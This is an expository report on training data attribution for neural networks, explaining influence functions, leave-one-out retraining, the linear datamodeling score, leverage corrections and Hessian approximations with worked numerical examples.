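# Tracing a neural network's predictions back to its training data: influence functions, gradient similarity and Fisher kernels, and where they fail

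## What it means to trace a prediction to training examples

Training data attribution means scoring a model's training examples by their effect on a particular output. It grew out of statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s looked for single observations that could pull a fitted line away from the rest of the data. In a typical modern case, a developer trains an image classifier on 50,000 labelled photographs, the classifier labels a new photograph "cat", and someone asks which training photographs made it do so.

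Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a new photograph "cat" may want to know which training photographs, if removed from the training set, would have changed the answer. This is a counterfactual question, and answering it directly requires retraining the model without those photographs. Koh and Liang (2017) posed it for neural networks in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*. The person may instead want to see training photographs that resemble the new one in the network's internal representation. If those were labeled "cat", then "cat" is a reasonable answer for the new one too. Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) study this kind of explanation in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*.

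The training images that most resemble a new picture are often also the ones that most affect its prediction. *Datamodels* (Ilyas, Park and colleagues, 2022) estimated the effect of each training image by retraining on many random subsets, and the images with the largest positive effects tended to be look-alikes from the same class. But if the training set contains two near-identical photographs of a cat that both resemble the new picture, removing either one changes almost nothing because the other remains. Images that look quite different from the new picture can also have a large effect. When Koh and Liang trained the top layer of a large image network to tell dogs from fish, some of the training images that most helped it classify a particular fish were photographs of dogs. In a separate model for handwritten digits, they found a training image of a 7 that made the model less likely to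 recognise another 7.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) makes a related distinction for language models. A contributive source influenced the output during training, while a corroborative source supports what the output says and need not have been in the training data.

### Loss, gradients and curvature

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters, which form a long vector $\theta$. The loss measures how wrong the network is on one example. For an input $x$ with correct label $y$, written together as $z$, the usual loss for a classifier is

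$$\ell(z;\theta) = -\log p(y \mid x;\theta),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives 2.30.

Training lowers the average loss over all $n$ training examples, $L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell(z_i;\theta)$. Gradient descent does this in small steps,

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta),$$

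where the gradient $\nabla L$ lists the derivative of the loss with respect to every parameter and $\eta$ sets the step size. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples. The order of the batches and the random starting parameters therefore leave their mark on the finished network, and two runs on identical data give somewhat different models.

The per-example gradient is the gradient of one example's loss, $g_i = \nabla_\theta \ell(z_i;\theta)$. It has one entry for every parameter, and its negative is the direction in which that example alone would push the network. Gradient-based attribution compares this vector with the gradient of the test case, $g_{\text{test}}$. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and the cosine then divides by both lengths:

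$$g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i = \sum_j g_{\text{test},j}\,g_{i,j}, \qquad \cos(g_{\text{test}},g_i) = \frac{g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i}{\|g_{\text{test}}\|\,\|g_i\|}.$$

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the dot product is 24 and the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Doubling one vector doubles the dot product but doesn't change the cosine.

One small gradient step on example $i$ alone changes the test loss by about $-\eta\, g_{\text{test}}\cdot g_i$, so the step lowers the test loss when the dot product is positive. This report uses the same sign convention, so **a positive influence score means that training on the example lowers the test loss.** Koh and Liang's formula has the opposite sign because it gives the change in test loss when the example gains weight, so this report reverses the sign of their values.

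A single step leaves out how the other training examples push back. That depends on curvature, which the Hessian records as a matrix of second derivatives:

$$H_{jk} = \frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_j\,\partial\theta_k}.$$

With a single parameter and the loss $L = \tfrac12 a\theta^2$, the Hessian is the number $a$. A small constant pull $b$ on the parameter moves the minimum by $b/a$. The same pull from one example therefore moves the parameter much further when the loss is nearly flat than when it curves steeply. Influence functions account for this by putting the inverse Hessian between the two gradients.

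### Convolutional networks, recurrent networks and transformers

A convolutional network slides small grids of weights across an image and uses the same weights to compute a weighted sum at every position. Its early layers typically respond to edges and patches of colour, and later layers combine these into larger patterns. A final layer turns the result into one score per class. Much of the evidence on attribution comes from ResNet-9, a small convolutional network.

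A recurrent network processes a sequence one element at a time. At every step it computes a new vector, the hidden state, from the previous hidden state and the current element, for instance $h_t = \tanh(W h_{t-1} + U x_t)$. The weights $W$ and $U$ are the same at every step. After the last word of a sentence, an output layer computes the prediction from the final state.

A transformer handles all the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) in parallel. In its attention layers, each token's vector takes in a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, with weights computed from dot products between the vectors. Other layers transform each token's vector separately, using the same parameters for every token. BERT and GPT-2 are transformers, as are most of today's large language models.

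All of these designs share weights across positions or time steps, so each example's gradient sums contributions from many places in the input.

### Retraining without one example

The most literal answer to the counterfactual question is the leave-one-out effect. Delete example $i$, retrain to get new parameters $\theta_{-i}$, and compare the losses on the test case:

$$\text{LOO}(z_i, z_{\text{test}}) = \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta).$$

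The result is positive when deleting the example increases the test loss, which agrees with the sign convention above. Scoring a whole training set of $n$ examples this way takes $n+1$ training runs, one on the full set and one for each example left out (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*).

Retraining a model once for each left-out example is slow but feasible when the model is tiny. Ilyas and colleagues cut the time to train a ResNet-9 on half of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs with 50,000 training images in ten classes, to 17 seconds. A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 such models a day. Leave-one-out runs use nearly the full training set and take roughly twice as long, so 50,000 would take that machine about two and a half days. No one can retrain a language model that many times when a single run takes weeks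 on thousands of processors.

Random variation between training runs greatly increases the computation needed. Deleting one image out of 50,000 usually changes the loss by less than a new random seed does, so the effect can be seen only by averaging over many runs. Using a hundred seeds per image would increase those two and a half days to about 250. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) needed 2,550 training runs to test the removal of 50 examples on GPT-2 small, with 50 seeds. Averaging can reveal the effect, as *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports for a small network trained on a dataset about concrete. The correlation between predicted and actual leave-one-out effects approached 90% once the averages covered hundreds of seeds.

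Leaving out many examples at once takes less computation than removing them one at a time. Hammoudeh and Lowd describe an estimator that trains models on random subsets and compares the average test loss of the models that saw example $i$ with that of the models that did not. Every model contributes to the estimate for every example, and 4,000 models were enough for the estimator's inventors to study CIFAR-10. Removing groups also reveals effects that removing single examples does not. Ilyas and colleagues found that for about half of the CIFAR-10 test images, removing fewer than 200 well-chosen training images makes the classifier mislabel the test image.

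Even with unlimited computing power, though, the counterfactual question would be underspecified. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that a score depends on which behaviour of the model one measures, what change one makes to the training data, and how the model then adapts. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing pictures for which they could compute accurate reference values. Measuring the raw class score instead of the loss gave a significantly different ranking of the training examples. Giving an example extra weight instead of removing it also changed the ranking. The effect of one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with the effect of re-optimising the model after a tiny change in weight. None of these disagreements came from poor approximation. So two attribution methods may disagree because one is inaccurate or because they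 accurately estimate different things, and a better algorithm fixes only the inaccuracy.

Feature similarity can also be interpreted as the effect of training on an example. Li and colleagues show that the dot product of two feature vectors equals, up to a constant, the exact effect of one artificial training step that ignores the training example's label. On this interpretation, a score based only on similarity doesn't account for what the model was trained to predict for that example.

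### Comparing scores with retrained models

Researchers who can afford some retraining check how well the scores predict its results. The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of predicted and actual values by both standard deviations, so it reaches 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. The Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks and ignores how far apart the values are. Without ties, for $m$ pairs whose ranks differ by $d_1,\dots,d_m$, it equals

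$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{m(m^2-1)}.$$

The most common test today is the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced. It works as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training set, often half of it each.
2. Retrain on every subset and record an output for the test case.
3. Predict that output by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
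4. Take the Spearman correlation between predictions and recorded outputs, and average it over many test cases.

In a toy case, four training examples, A to D, have influence scores of 0.5, 0.3, −0.4 and 0.1. The output we record is the margin, which is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the wrong classes. The margin generally rises as the loss falls. The retraining results here are invented.

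| Subset | Sum of scores | Margin after retraining | Predicted rank | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.8 | 2.1 | 1 | 1 |
| A, C | 0.1 | 1.6 | 3 | 2 |
| B, D | 0.4 | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| C, D | −0.3 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |

Two ranks are off by one, so $\sum d_k^2 = 2$ and the LDS for this test case is $1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. The Pearson correlation of the same numbers is 0.87.

Real evaluations use far more subsets. Park and colleagues recommend 100 to 500 models, and *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) uses 100 subsets, each with several seeds. This still takes much less compute than one run per example, but the resulting number needs careful interpretation.

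Variation between random seeds lowers the measured correlation. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with $R$ retrainings per subset, the measured Pearson correlation is the true one divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds relative to the variance due to the choice of subset. They report a $\lambda$ of 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for BERT on QNLI, a language task. With the usual five seeds, a perfect method would reach only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.98 on QNLI. This alone makes it risky to compare raw scores across datasets.

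Using few subsets also biases the result. Suppose the true Spearman correlation is 0.5 and Kendall's tau (the share of subset pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order) is 0.35. By the formula that Vary and colleagues use, the measured Spearman correlation would average 0.41 with four subsets and 0.496 with a hundred. Averaging over thousands of test cases does not remove this bias. By correcting for it, they matched the accuracy of 96 subsets with 32.

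The LDS also evaluates only sums of scores. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a predictor that allows for interactions between groups of training data. Its direct predictions had a correlation of 0.738 with the retraining results, but the individual scores derived from it had an LDS of only 0.386. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) warns that a single very inaccurate score can distort the sum for every subset that includes that example. An alternative test is to remove only the top-ranked examples, retrain, and check whether the prediction changes as expected. This is closer to what the person with the cat photograph wanted to know, since an LDS computed on random halves of the data is weak evidence about whether any individual score is right.

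### Judging the top example as an explanation

Explanation by resemblance calls for a different check, which takes much less compute because it needs no retraining. The simplest version is to look at the highest-scoring training examples and decide whether they make sense. Park and colleagues call this useful as a sanity check but subjective and unreliable. Hanawa and colleagues instead use automatic tests, such as whether the top example belongs to the class that the model predicted. They reason that users will distrust a correct answer of "cat" if the evidence offered is a picture of a dog. A score that ranked one of Koh and Liang's helpful dog images first for the photograph of a fish would fail this test, even if it accurately predicted the result of retraining.

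## How influence functions estimate the effect of removing an example

Influence functions estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They approximate how the trained model's parameters would change if the example's weight in the training loss changed slightly, then extrapolate to removing the example completely.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, which studies how much a few unusual observations can distort an estimate. Hampel (1974) treated an estimator, such as an average or a fitted slope, as a function of the whole distribution of the data and studied its first derivative. This derivative keeps growing for the average as an observation moves away from the others, but levels off for the median, so a single extreme value has only a limited effect on the median. Jaeckel had described the same method in an unpublished Bell Laboratories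 memorandum of 1972 as the "infinitesimal jackknife", a name that refers to the ordinary jackknife, which recomputes an estimate with observations left out.

Cook and Weisberg warned in *Characterizations of an empirical influence function for detecting influential cases in regression* (1980) that a few cases can dominate a least-squares fit, which may then describe those cases better than the overall trend. Datasets were small at the time, and one experiment in the paper had 24 observations and 10 parameters. Koh and Liang took the formula from Cook and Weisberg's 1982 book, *Residuals and Influence in Regression*, and made it practical for models with thousands of parameters by applying the inverse Hessian without writing the matrix out.

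### Deriving the formula

In the average loss $L(\theta)$, every training example has weight $1/n$. Give example $z_i$ a little extra weight $\varepsilon$ and refit the model:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\; \big[L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\big].$$

When $\varepsilon = 0$, $\theta(\varepsilon)$ is the trained model. Setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$ removes the example from the sum, so $\theta(-1/n)$ is exactly the leave-one-out model $\theta_{-i}$.

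At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z_i;\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

This step assumes that training reached a minimum. If training stopped early, some gradient is left over. Koh and Liang show that this leftover gradient then contributes a part of the parameter change that is the same whichever example gains weight. The formula approximates the rest of the change.

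The equation holds for every small $\varepsilon$, so the derivative of its left side with respect to $\varepsilon$ is also zero:

$$\big[\nabla^2 L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla^2\ell(z_i;\theta(\varepsilon))\big]\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z_i;\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0$ this reduces to $H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -g_i$, where $H$ is the Hessian and $g_i$ the per-example gradient.

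Influence functions use the second derivatives of the loss. The hinge loss of a linear support vector machine falls in a straight line to a kink and is flat after it, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. Koh and Liang trained such a model to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, then retrained it repeatedly, each time leaving out one of the 100 most influential images. The influence scores considerably overestimated the effect of removing an image. When they kept the trained weights but computed the scores from a slightly smoothed hinge loss, the scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the retraining results.

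The next step solves for the parameter change:

$$\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon}\Big|_{\varepsilon=0} = -H^{-1}g_i.$$

This requires the Hessian to be invertible. If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and a tiny change to the loss can move the minimum any distance in that direction. The Hessian must also be positive definite, meaning the loss curves upward in every direction. If the loss curves downward in some direction, the trained model isn't at a minimum, and the formula moves the parameters the wrong way along that direction.

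To estimate the effect of removal, multiply the derivative by $-1/n$:

$$\theta_{-i} - \theta \approx \frac{1}{n}H^{-1}g_i.$$

The formula is approximate because the derivative describes an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, whereas removing the example reduces its weight from $1/n$ to zero. The formula assumes that the parameters change almost linearly with the weight over that range.

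Finally, the chain rule converts the parameter change into a change in test loss:

$$\ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta_{-i}) - \ell(z_{\text{test}};\theta) \;\approx\; \frac{1}{n}\,g_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

The right-hand side is the influence score. This step assumes that the test loss is also close to linear over the distance the parameters move. Like the leave-one-out effect, the score is positive when removing the example would raise the test loss. Many papers omit the factor $1/n$, which doesn't affect the ranking of examples.

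### A line through three points

A model with a single parameter is enough to see how far the estimate can be off. Let $f(x) = \theta x$ with loss $\tfrac12(\theta x - y)^2$, and fit it to the points (1, 1), (1, 2) and (2, 2). The best slope is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2} = \frac{1+2+4}{1+1+4} = \frac{7}{6} \approx 1.167.$$

Each point's loss has gradient $x(\theta x - y)$ and second derivative $x^2$. The second derivatives sum to 6, so $nH = 6$, and the formula estimates the change in slope as the gradient divided by 6. This is the most favourable case for the formula, because the loss is exactly quadratic and has one minimum, which the fit reaches.

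| Point removed | Gradient | New slope | Actual change | Formula | Leverage $h$ | Formula ÷ $(1-h)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.167 | 1.200 | +0.033 | +0.028 | 0.167 | +0.033 |
| (1, 2) | −0.833 | 1.000 | −0.167 | −0.139 | 0.167 | −0.167 |
| (2, 2) | 0.667 | 1.500 | +0.333 | +0.111 | 0.667 | +0.333 |

Removing (2, 2) changes the slope twice as much as removing (1, 2). The formula predicts only a third of the change from removing (2, 2), so it wrongly identifies (1, 2) as the most influential point.

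The error comes from the change in curvature. Removing (2, 2) removes its contribution to the gradient, which the formula accounts for. It also lowers the curvature from 6 to 2, but the formula still divides by 6.

Statisticians measure this with the leverage of a point, which in this model is

$$h_i = \frac{x_i^2}{\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

The leverage $h_i$ is also how much the fitted value at $x_i$ changes when $y_i$ rises by one. For several features, it is $h_i = x_i^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x_i$, where the rows of $X$ are the inputs. Dividing the estimate by $1-h_i$ replaces the full curvature, 6, with the curvature without the example, $6 \times (1 - \tfrac46) = 2$. This correction makes the estimate exact, as the last column shows, and it does so for any least-squares regression.

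So even in a linear model the influence function is a first-order estimate, and it understates the influence of unusual points the most. An extreme input also tends to pull the fitted line towards itself, which gives it a small residual and therefore a modest gradient. The leverages in a regression add up to the number of parameters (here, one), so their average is the number of parameters divided by the number of examples. With 50,000 examples and 500 parameters, the average leverage is 0.01, and the correction hardly matters for a typical example.

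*Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that influence functions can fail even for linear models, where they are commonly thought to be accurate. It constructs regression problems in which the example with the highest influence score is not the one whose removal changes the prediction most, and proves that such cases arise in a family of datasets. The scores can still correlate well with the true effects overall, but they go wrong on the extreme examples, which are the ones that matter when searching for the most influential example.

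The leverage correction makes the estimated change in slope exact, but the estimated change in test loss is still approximate. Take a test case with $x = 3$ and $y = 3$. The prediction is 3.5, the loss is 0.125 and the gradient is 1.5. For (2, 2), the influence score is $1.5 \times 0.111 = 0.167$, but removing the point raises the prediction to 4.5 and the loss to 1.125, an increase of 1.0. Correcting for leverage raises the estimate to 0.5, and the remaining 0.5 comes from the curvature of the test loss. For (1, 2), the score is −0.208, but removing the point lowers the loss by only 0.125. A loss that curves upward lies above its tangent line, so a straight-line estimate understates increases and overstates decreases.

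### Retraining tests on logistic regression

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of features into a class probability. With mild regularisation (a penalty on large weights), its loss has a single minimum. But the curvature of the loss changes with the parameters, so only retraining gives the exact effect of removing an example.

Koh and Liang ran this test on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in ten classes, using a model with 7,840 parameters trained on 55,000 images. They picked a test image that the model misclassified, computed the influence score of every training image, and took the 500 with the largest absolute scores. They then removed these images one at a time, retraining after each removal, and plotted the actual change in test loss against the predicted change. They report that the two "matched closely" but give no correlation for this model. The often-quoted correlation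 of 0.86 is for their small convolutional network.

For two classes with labels $y = \pm1$, the score has a form that shows where it comes from. Writing $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$, it equals

$$\frac{1}{n}\; y_{\text{test}}\,y \cdot \sigma(-y_{\text{test}}\theta^\top x_{\text{test}}) \cdot \sigma(-y\,\theta^\top x) \cdot x_{\text{test}}^\top H^{-1} x.$$

The two $\sigma$ terms are the probabilities that the model gives to the wrong label, one for the test case and one for the training example. So a training example that the model classifies correctly with near certainty has almost no influence, even if it closely resembles the test case. When Koh and Liang dropped the training example's $\sigma$ term for a model that classifies images of 1s and 7s, many training images that should have scored near zero appeared influential.

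The inverse Hessian gives less weight to directions in which a parameter change would raise the loss on many other examples. Without it, every training 7 appears to help a test 7 and every 1 appears to harm it. This is because pixel values are never negative, so the product $x_{\text{test}}\cdot x$ can't be negative, and the sign of the estimated influence depends only on the labels. With the inverse Hessian included, many of the harmful images are 7s.

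The MNIST test had about seven images for every parameter, and its model was regularised, so leverage was probably low for most images. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, tested less favourable conditions. They trained logistic regression on fixed features from five datasets of images, emails and sounds, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removing the examples.

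Their remedy carries the leverage correction over to classification. They divide each example's estimated parameter change by $1 - h_i$, where

$$h_i = p_i(1-p_i)\;x_i^\top (nH)^{-1} x_i$$

and $p_i$ is the predicted probability of the positive class. With this change the predictions fell close to the retraining results in essentially every case, for negligible extra computing time.

The correction matters more when there is less data per parameter. On film reviews with 512 features, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the corrected and uncorrected estimates agreed when reviews far outnumbered features, but the uncorrected ones became less accurate as the number of reviews was cut. On photographs of dogs and fish, with 2,048 features and 1,800 images, plain influence functions were accurate only under strong regularisation. Most neural networks have far more parameters than training examples,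 so the favourable result on MNIST may not hold for them.

### Finding mislabelled and misleading data

Influence scores can direct a person's attention to a few examples in a large dataset. Koh and Liang took 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped the labels of a random 10%, and trained logistic regression on the words. They then ranked the emails by self-influence, the score of an example on itself:

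$$\frac{1}{n}\,g_i^\top H^{-1} g_i.$$

An email's influence on its own loss estimates how much higher that loss would be if the model had never trained on the email. A simulated reviewer checked emails in descending order of this estimate and corrected each flipped label it found. Across 40 repetitions, this repaired the dataset with fewer checks than random order or descending order of training loss.

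Leverage may explain why self-influence does better than training loss. For least squares, self-influence is the squared residual times the leverage. A mislabelled email full of rare words may have a low training loss because the model can fit it through those words alone, but its high leverage keeps it near the top of the list.

In another experiment, Koh and Liang studied a model that fails because its training data don't represent the people it is used on. The model predicted hospital readmission for diabetic patients from 20,000 records with 127 features each. Only 24 of the patients were children under ten, and 3 of those had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed the records of 20 children who had not been readmitted, which left 3 readmissions among 4 children, and the retrained model misclassified many children in the test set. The influence scores for one misclassified child exposed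 the problem, because the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. The child who had not been readmitted had a strongly positive score, and the other three had strongly negative scores. The model's weights didn't expose the problem, because 14 features had larger weights than the one marking a patient as a child.

In both cases the scores only had to rank the right examples highest. The scores are less reliable for estimating the size of an effect, as Rubinstein and Hopkins found when they planted mislabelled images. For example, they added a test image of a car to the training set with the label "truck", then estimated how removing the copy would change the prediction for that image. Over many such images, plain influence functions tended to underestimate the change, and the leverage-corrected version came much closer.

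### Removing a group of examples

The estimated effect of removing a group of examples is the sum of its members' influence scores, so one pass over the training set gives an estimate for every possible group. But if each member's effect is underestimated, the errors add up rather than cancel. The sum also ignores how the members interact.

Both problems appear when two of the three points leave the earlier example at once.

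| Points removed | Actual change in slope | Sum of formula estimates | Sum of exact single effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) and (1, 2) | −0.167 | −0.111 | −0.133 |
| (1, 1) and (2, 2) | +0.833 | +0.139 | +0.367 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 2) | −0.167 | −0.028 | +0.167 |

In the middle row, the influence estimate is six times too small. In the last row, adding the exact effects of the single removals gives the wrong sign. Removing (1, 2) lowers the slope by 0.167 when the other two points are present, but by 0.5 once (2, 2) is gone, because the loss then has less curvature to limit the change.

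To get all three rows right, add the gradients of the removed set $S$ first and then divide by the curvature of the examples that remain:

$$\theta_{-S} - \theta \;\approx\; \Big(\sum_{j\notin S}\nabla^2\ell(z_j;\theta)\Big)^{-1}\sum_{i\in S} g_i.$$

A Newton step approximates the loss without the removed group by a quadratic around the old parameters, then moves to that quadratic's minimum. It is exact for squared loss. It takes much more computing than influence functions because it requires a new inverse Hessian for each group, whereas influence functions reuse a single one.

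Near-duplicates are where sums go most wrong. Hu and colleagues show that in least-squares regression, if a training set contains $c$ copies of an example with leverage $h$ each, removing all of them changes a prediction by

$$\frac{c\,(1-h)}{1-ch}$$

times as much as removing one. For two copies with leverage 0.4 the factor is 6. This is the regression version of the two near-identical cat photographs: each gets a low score, and the sum of two low scores is still low.

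The method has worked better on real groups of data than these examples suggest. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, trained logistic regression on five datasets and built 1,700 groups from each, containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training examples. They chose most of the groups to be hard cases, such as clusters of similar examples or examples with large scores of the same sign. The Spearman correlation between predicted and actual effects ranged from 0.89 to 0.99, even though the predicted sizes were often far off. The predictions were usually too small, except for groups with negative scores on the test loss, where a loss that curves upward would make the predictions too large.

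Part of that study used groups that already existed in the data. In a set of sentence pairs written by paid workers, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of removing one worker's examples was 0.77 to 0.86, depending on the genre. Test performance got worse when Koh and colleagues retrained without the 35,000 examples from the most prolific worker. Across all workers, though, the number of examples a worker wrote did not predict their influence.

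The mathematics does not guarantee such high correlations. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data in which the influence estimate and the Newton step have opposite signs for some groups. But on their real datasets, the Newton step was close to the retraining result in most settings, so most of the error in the influence estimates came from ignoring the curvature lost when a group is removed.

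Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, worked out how fast these errors grow. They analysed logistic regression on random Gaussian features, with $n$ examples, $d$ features and $k$ examples removed at random, where $k$ and $d$ are both far smaller than $\sqrt n$. Up to logarithmic factors, the typical errors in the parameters are

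$$\text{Newton step: } \frac{kd}{n^2}, \qquad \text{gap between Newton step and influence: } \frac{k^{3/2}d^{1/2} + k^{1/2}d^{3/2}}{n^2}.$$

With 100 features for every removed example, the gap is roughly ten times the Newton step's error. For the group that maximizes the gap, the gap contains a term in $k^2$, so once the number of removed examples $k$ exceeds the number of features $d$, doubling the group roughly quadruples the gap.

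To find influential groups, Hu and colleagues recommend removing the top-ranked example, recomputing the scores of the others, and repeating. This takes more computing than using a fixed list of scores, but it picks up interactions that the list misses. It found more influential groups in their experiments, including some on neural networks. They also question the linear datamodeling score because it relies on sums of individual scores, so a method that exactly predicts the effect of removing each example alone can still do badly on it when the examples interact.

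## Approximating and inverting the curvature matrix

Computing an influence score requires the inverse of the Hessian. This is manageable for a model with a few thousand parameters, but even a small neural network can have a million. Its Hessian has $10^{12}$ entries, which take up four terabytes at four bytes each. For $n$ examples and $p$ parameters, *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) estimates that forming the matrix takes about $np^2$ operations and inverting it takes about $p^3$, which is $10^{27}$ for a model with a billion parameters.

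In a deep network the inverse often doesn't exist anyway. Take a network with two weights and output $w_2\max(0, w_1x)$, set both weights to 1, and train it with squared loss on a single example with input 1 and target $y$. The Hessian is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2-y \\ 2-y & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the target is 1, the network fits it perfectly and every entry of the Hessian is 1. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount leaves the output almost unchanged, so the loss is flat in that direction and the Hessian has no inverse. If the target is 0, the loss curves downward in the same direction, and the Hessian's eigenvalues, which are the curvatures along its principal directions, are 3 and −1.

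### Flat directions and damping

A nearly flat direction causes trouble too. Suppose the curvature matrix has 1 and 0.001 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the test gradient is (1, 0.1). Training example A has gradient (1, 0) and B has gradient (0, 0.1). Omitting the factor $1/n$, their plain dot products with the test gradient are 1 and 0.01, so A looks a hundred times as important. The inverse multiplies the second coordinate by 1,000, which raises B's score to 10. If the small eigenvalue were −0.001, B's score would be −10.

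Damping adds a constant $\lambda$ to every eigenvalue before the inversion.

| Damping $\lambda$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 10.000 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 5.000 |
| 0.01 | 0.990 | 0.909 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 0.099 |

Damping by $\lambda$ multiplies the contribution of a direction with eigenvalue $\sigma$ by $\sigma/(\sigma+\lambda)$. It barely affects A, but it reverses the ranking once $\lambda$ reaches 0.01. Very heavy damping gives the same ranking as the plain dot product.

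Damping also slightly changes what the score estimates. It has the same effect as adding a penalty on the squared distance from the trained parameters, so the score reflects what removing an example would do if that penalty kept the network near those parameters.

*Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* split the solution into parts with different levels of curvature and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for good influence estimates. A large score like B's is therefore not necessarily numerical noise, and damping that is too heavy discards useful information.

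### Solving for one test case at a time

Scoring training examples for a test case requires only the vector $s = (H+\lambda I)^{-1}g_{\text{test}}$, whose dot product with each training gradient gives that example's score. Iterative methods build up $s$ from products of the Hessian $H$ with vectors, which can be computed without forming the matrix. Each product $Hv$ is the gradient of the single number $\nabla L\cdot v$, and computing it takes a small multiple of the time needed for an ordinary gradient.

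Conjugate gradients is the standard iterative method for large positive definite matrices. It finds $s$ as the minimum of the quadratic

$$\tfrac12 s^\top(H+\lambda I)s - s^\top g_{\text{test}},$$

choosing each new search direction so that a step along it doesn't undo the progress of earlier steps. In exact arithmetic it needs at most $p$ steps, so two for the example above. Nothing is lost in principle, but each step needs a pass over the full training set. Estimating the products from small random batches makes the directions interfere with each other again. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) gives this as the reason why the method is uncommon for influence functions in neural networks.

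Koh and Liang instead used LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-Order Algorithm), which accepts small batches. It extends the series $1/a = 1 + (1-a) + (1-a)^2 + \dots$ from numbers to matrices:

$$r_0 = g_{\text{test}}, \qquad r_j = g_{\text{test}} + \big(I - \alpha(\tilde H + \lambda I)\big)\,r_{j-1}.$$

Here $\tilde H$ is the curvature estimated from a fresh batch, and $\alpha r_j$ approaches $s$. With exact curvature, the series converges if $\alpha$ is below $1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue.

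The steepest direction therefore limits the step size, so flat directions converge slowly. In the example with no damping and $\alpha = 0.9$, A's score is almost right after a few terms, but B's reaches only 9% of its full value after 100 terms, 59% after 1,000 and 99% after 5,000. Stopping early acts as implicit damping. After 100 terms, B's score is 0.86 instead of 10, which puts it below A.

*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) shows that noise can also keep LiSSA from converging if the batches are too small, and derives suitable settings from the largest eigenvalue and the sum of all eigenvalues. It finds that LiSSA remains feasible on large models if the damping is large enough. Even then, each new test case needs its own run, often with thousands of steps.

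### The Gauss-Newton and Fisher matrices

Both methods need a matrix without negative eigenvalues. The Hessian splits into two parts, one of which has this property:

$$H = \underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top C_i J_i}_{G} \;+\; \frac1n\sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta f_k(x_i).$$

Here $J_i$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs $f_k(x_i)$ with respect to the parameters, $C_i$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those outputs, and $r_{ik}$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to output $k$. For squared loss, $r_{ik}$ is the prediction minus the target. The first part, $G$, is the Gauss-Newton matrix. It has no negative eigenvalues if the loss is convex in the outputs, which is true of squared loss and the usual classification loss.

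Using $G$ alone ignores the curvature of the network's outputs as functions of the parameters. In the two-weight network, $G$ has eigenvalues 2 and 0 whatever the target. It therefore avoids the Hessian's eigenvalue of −1 when the target is 0, but it still needs damping to be invertible. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix as standard practice.

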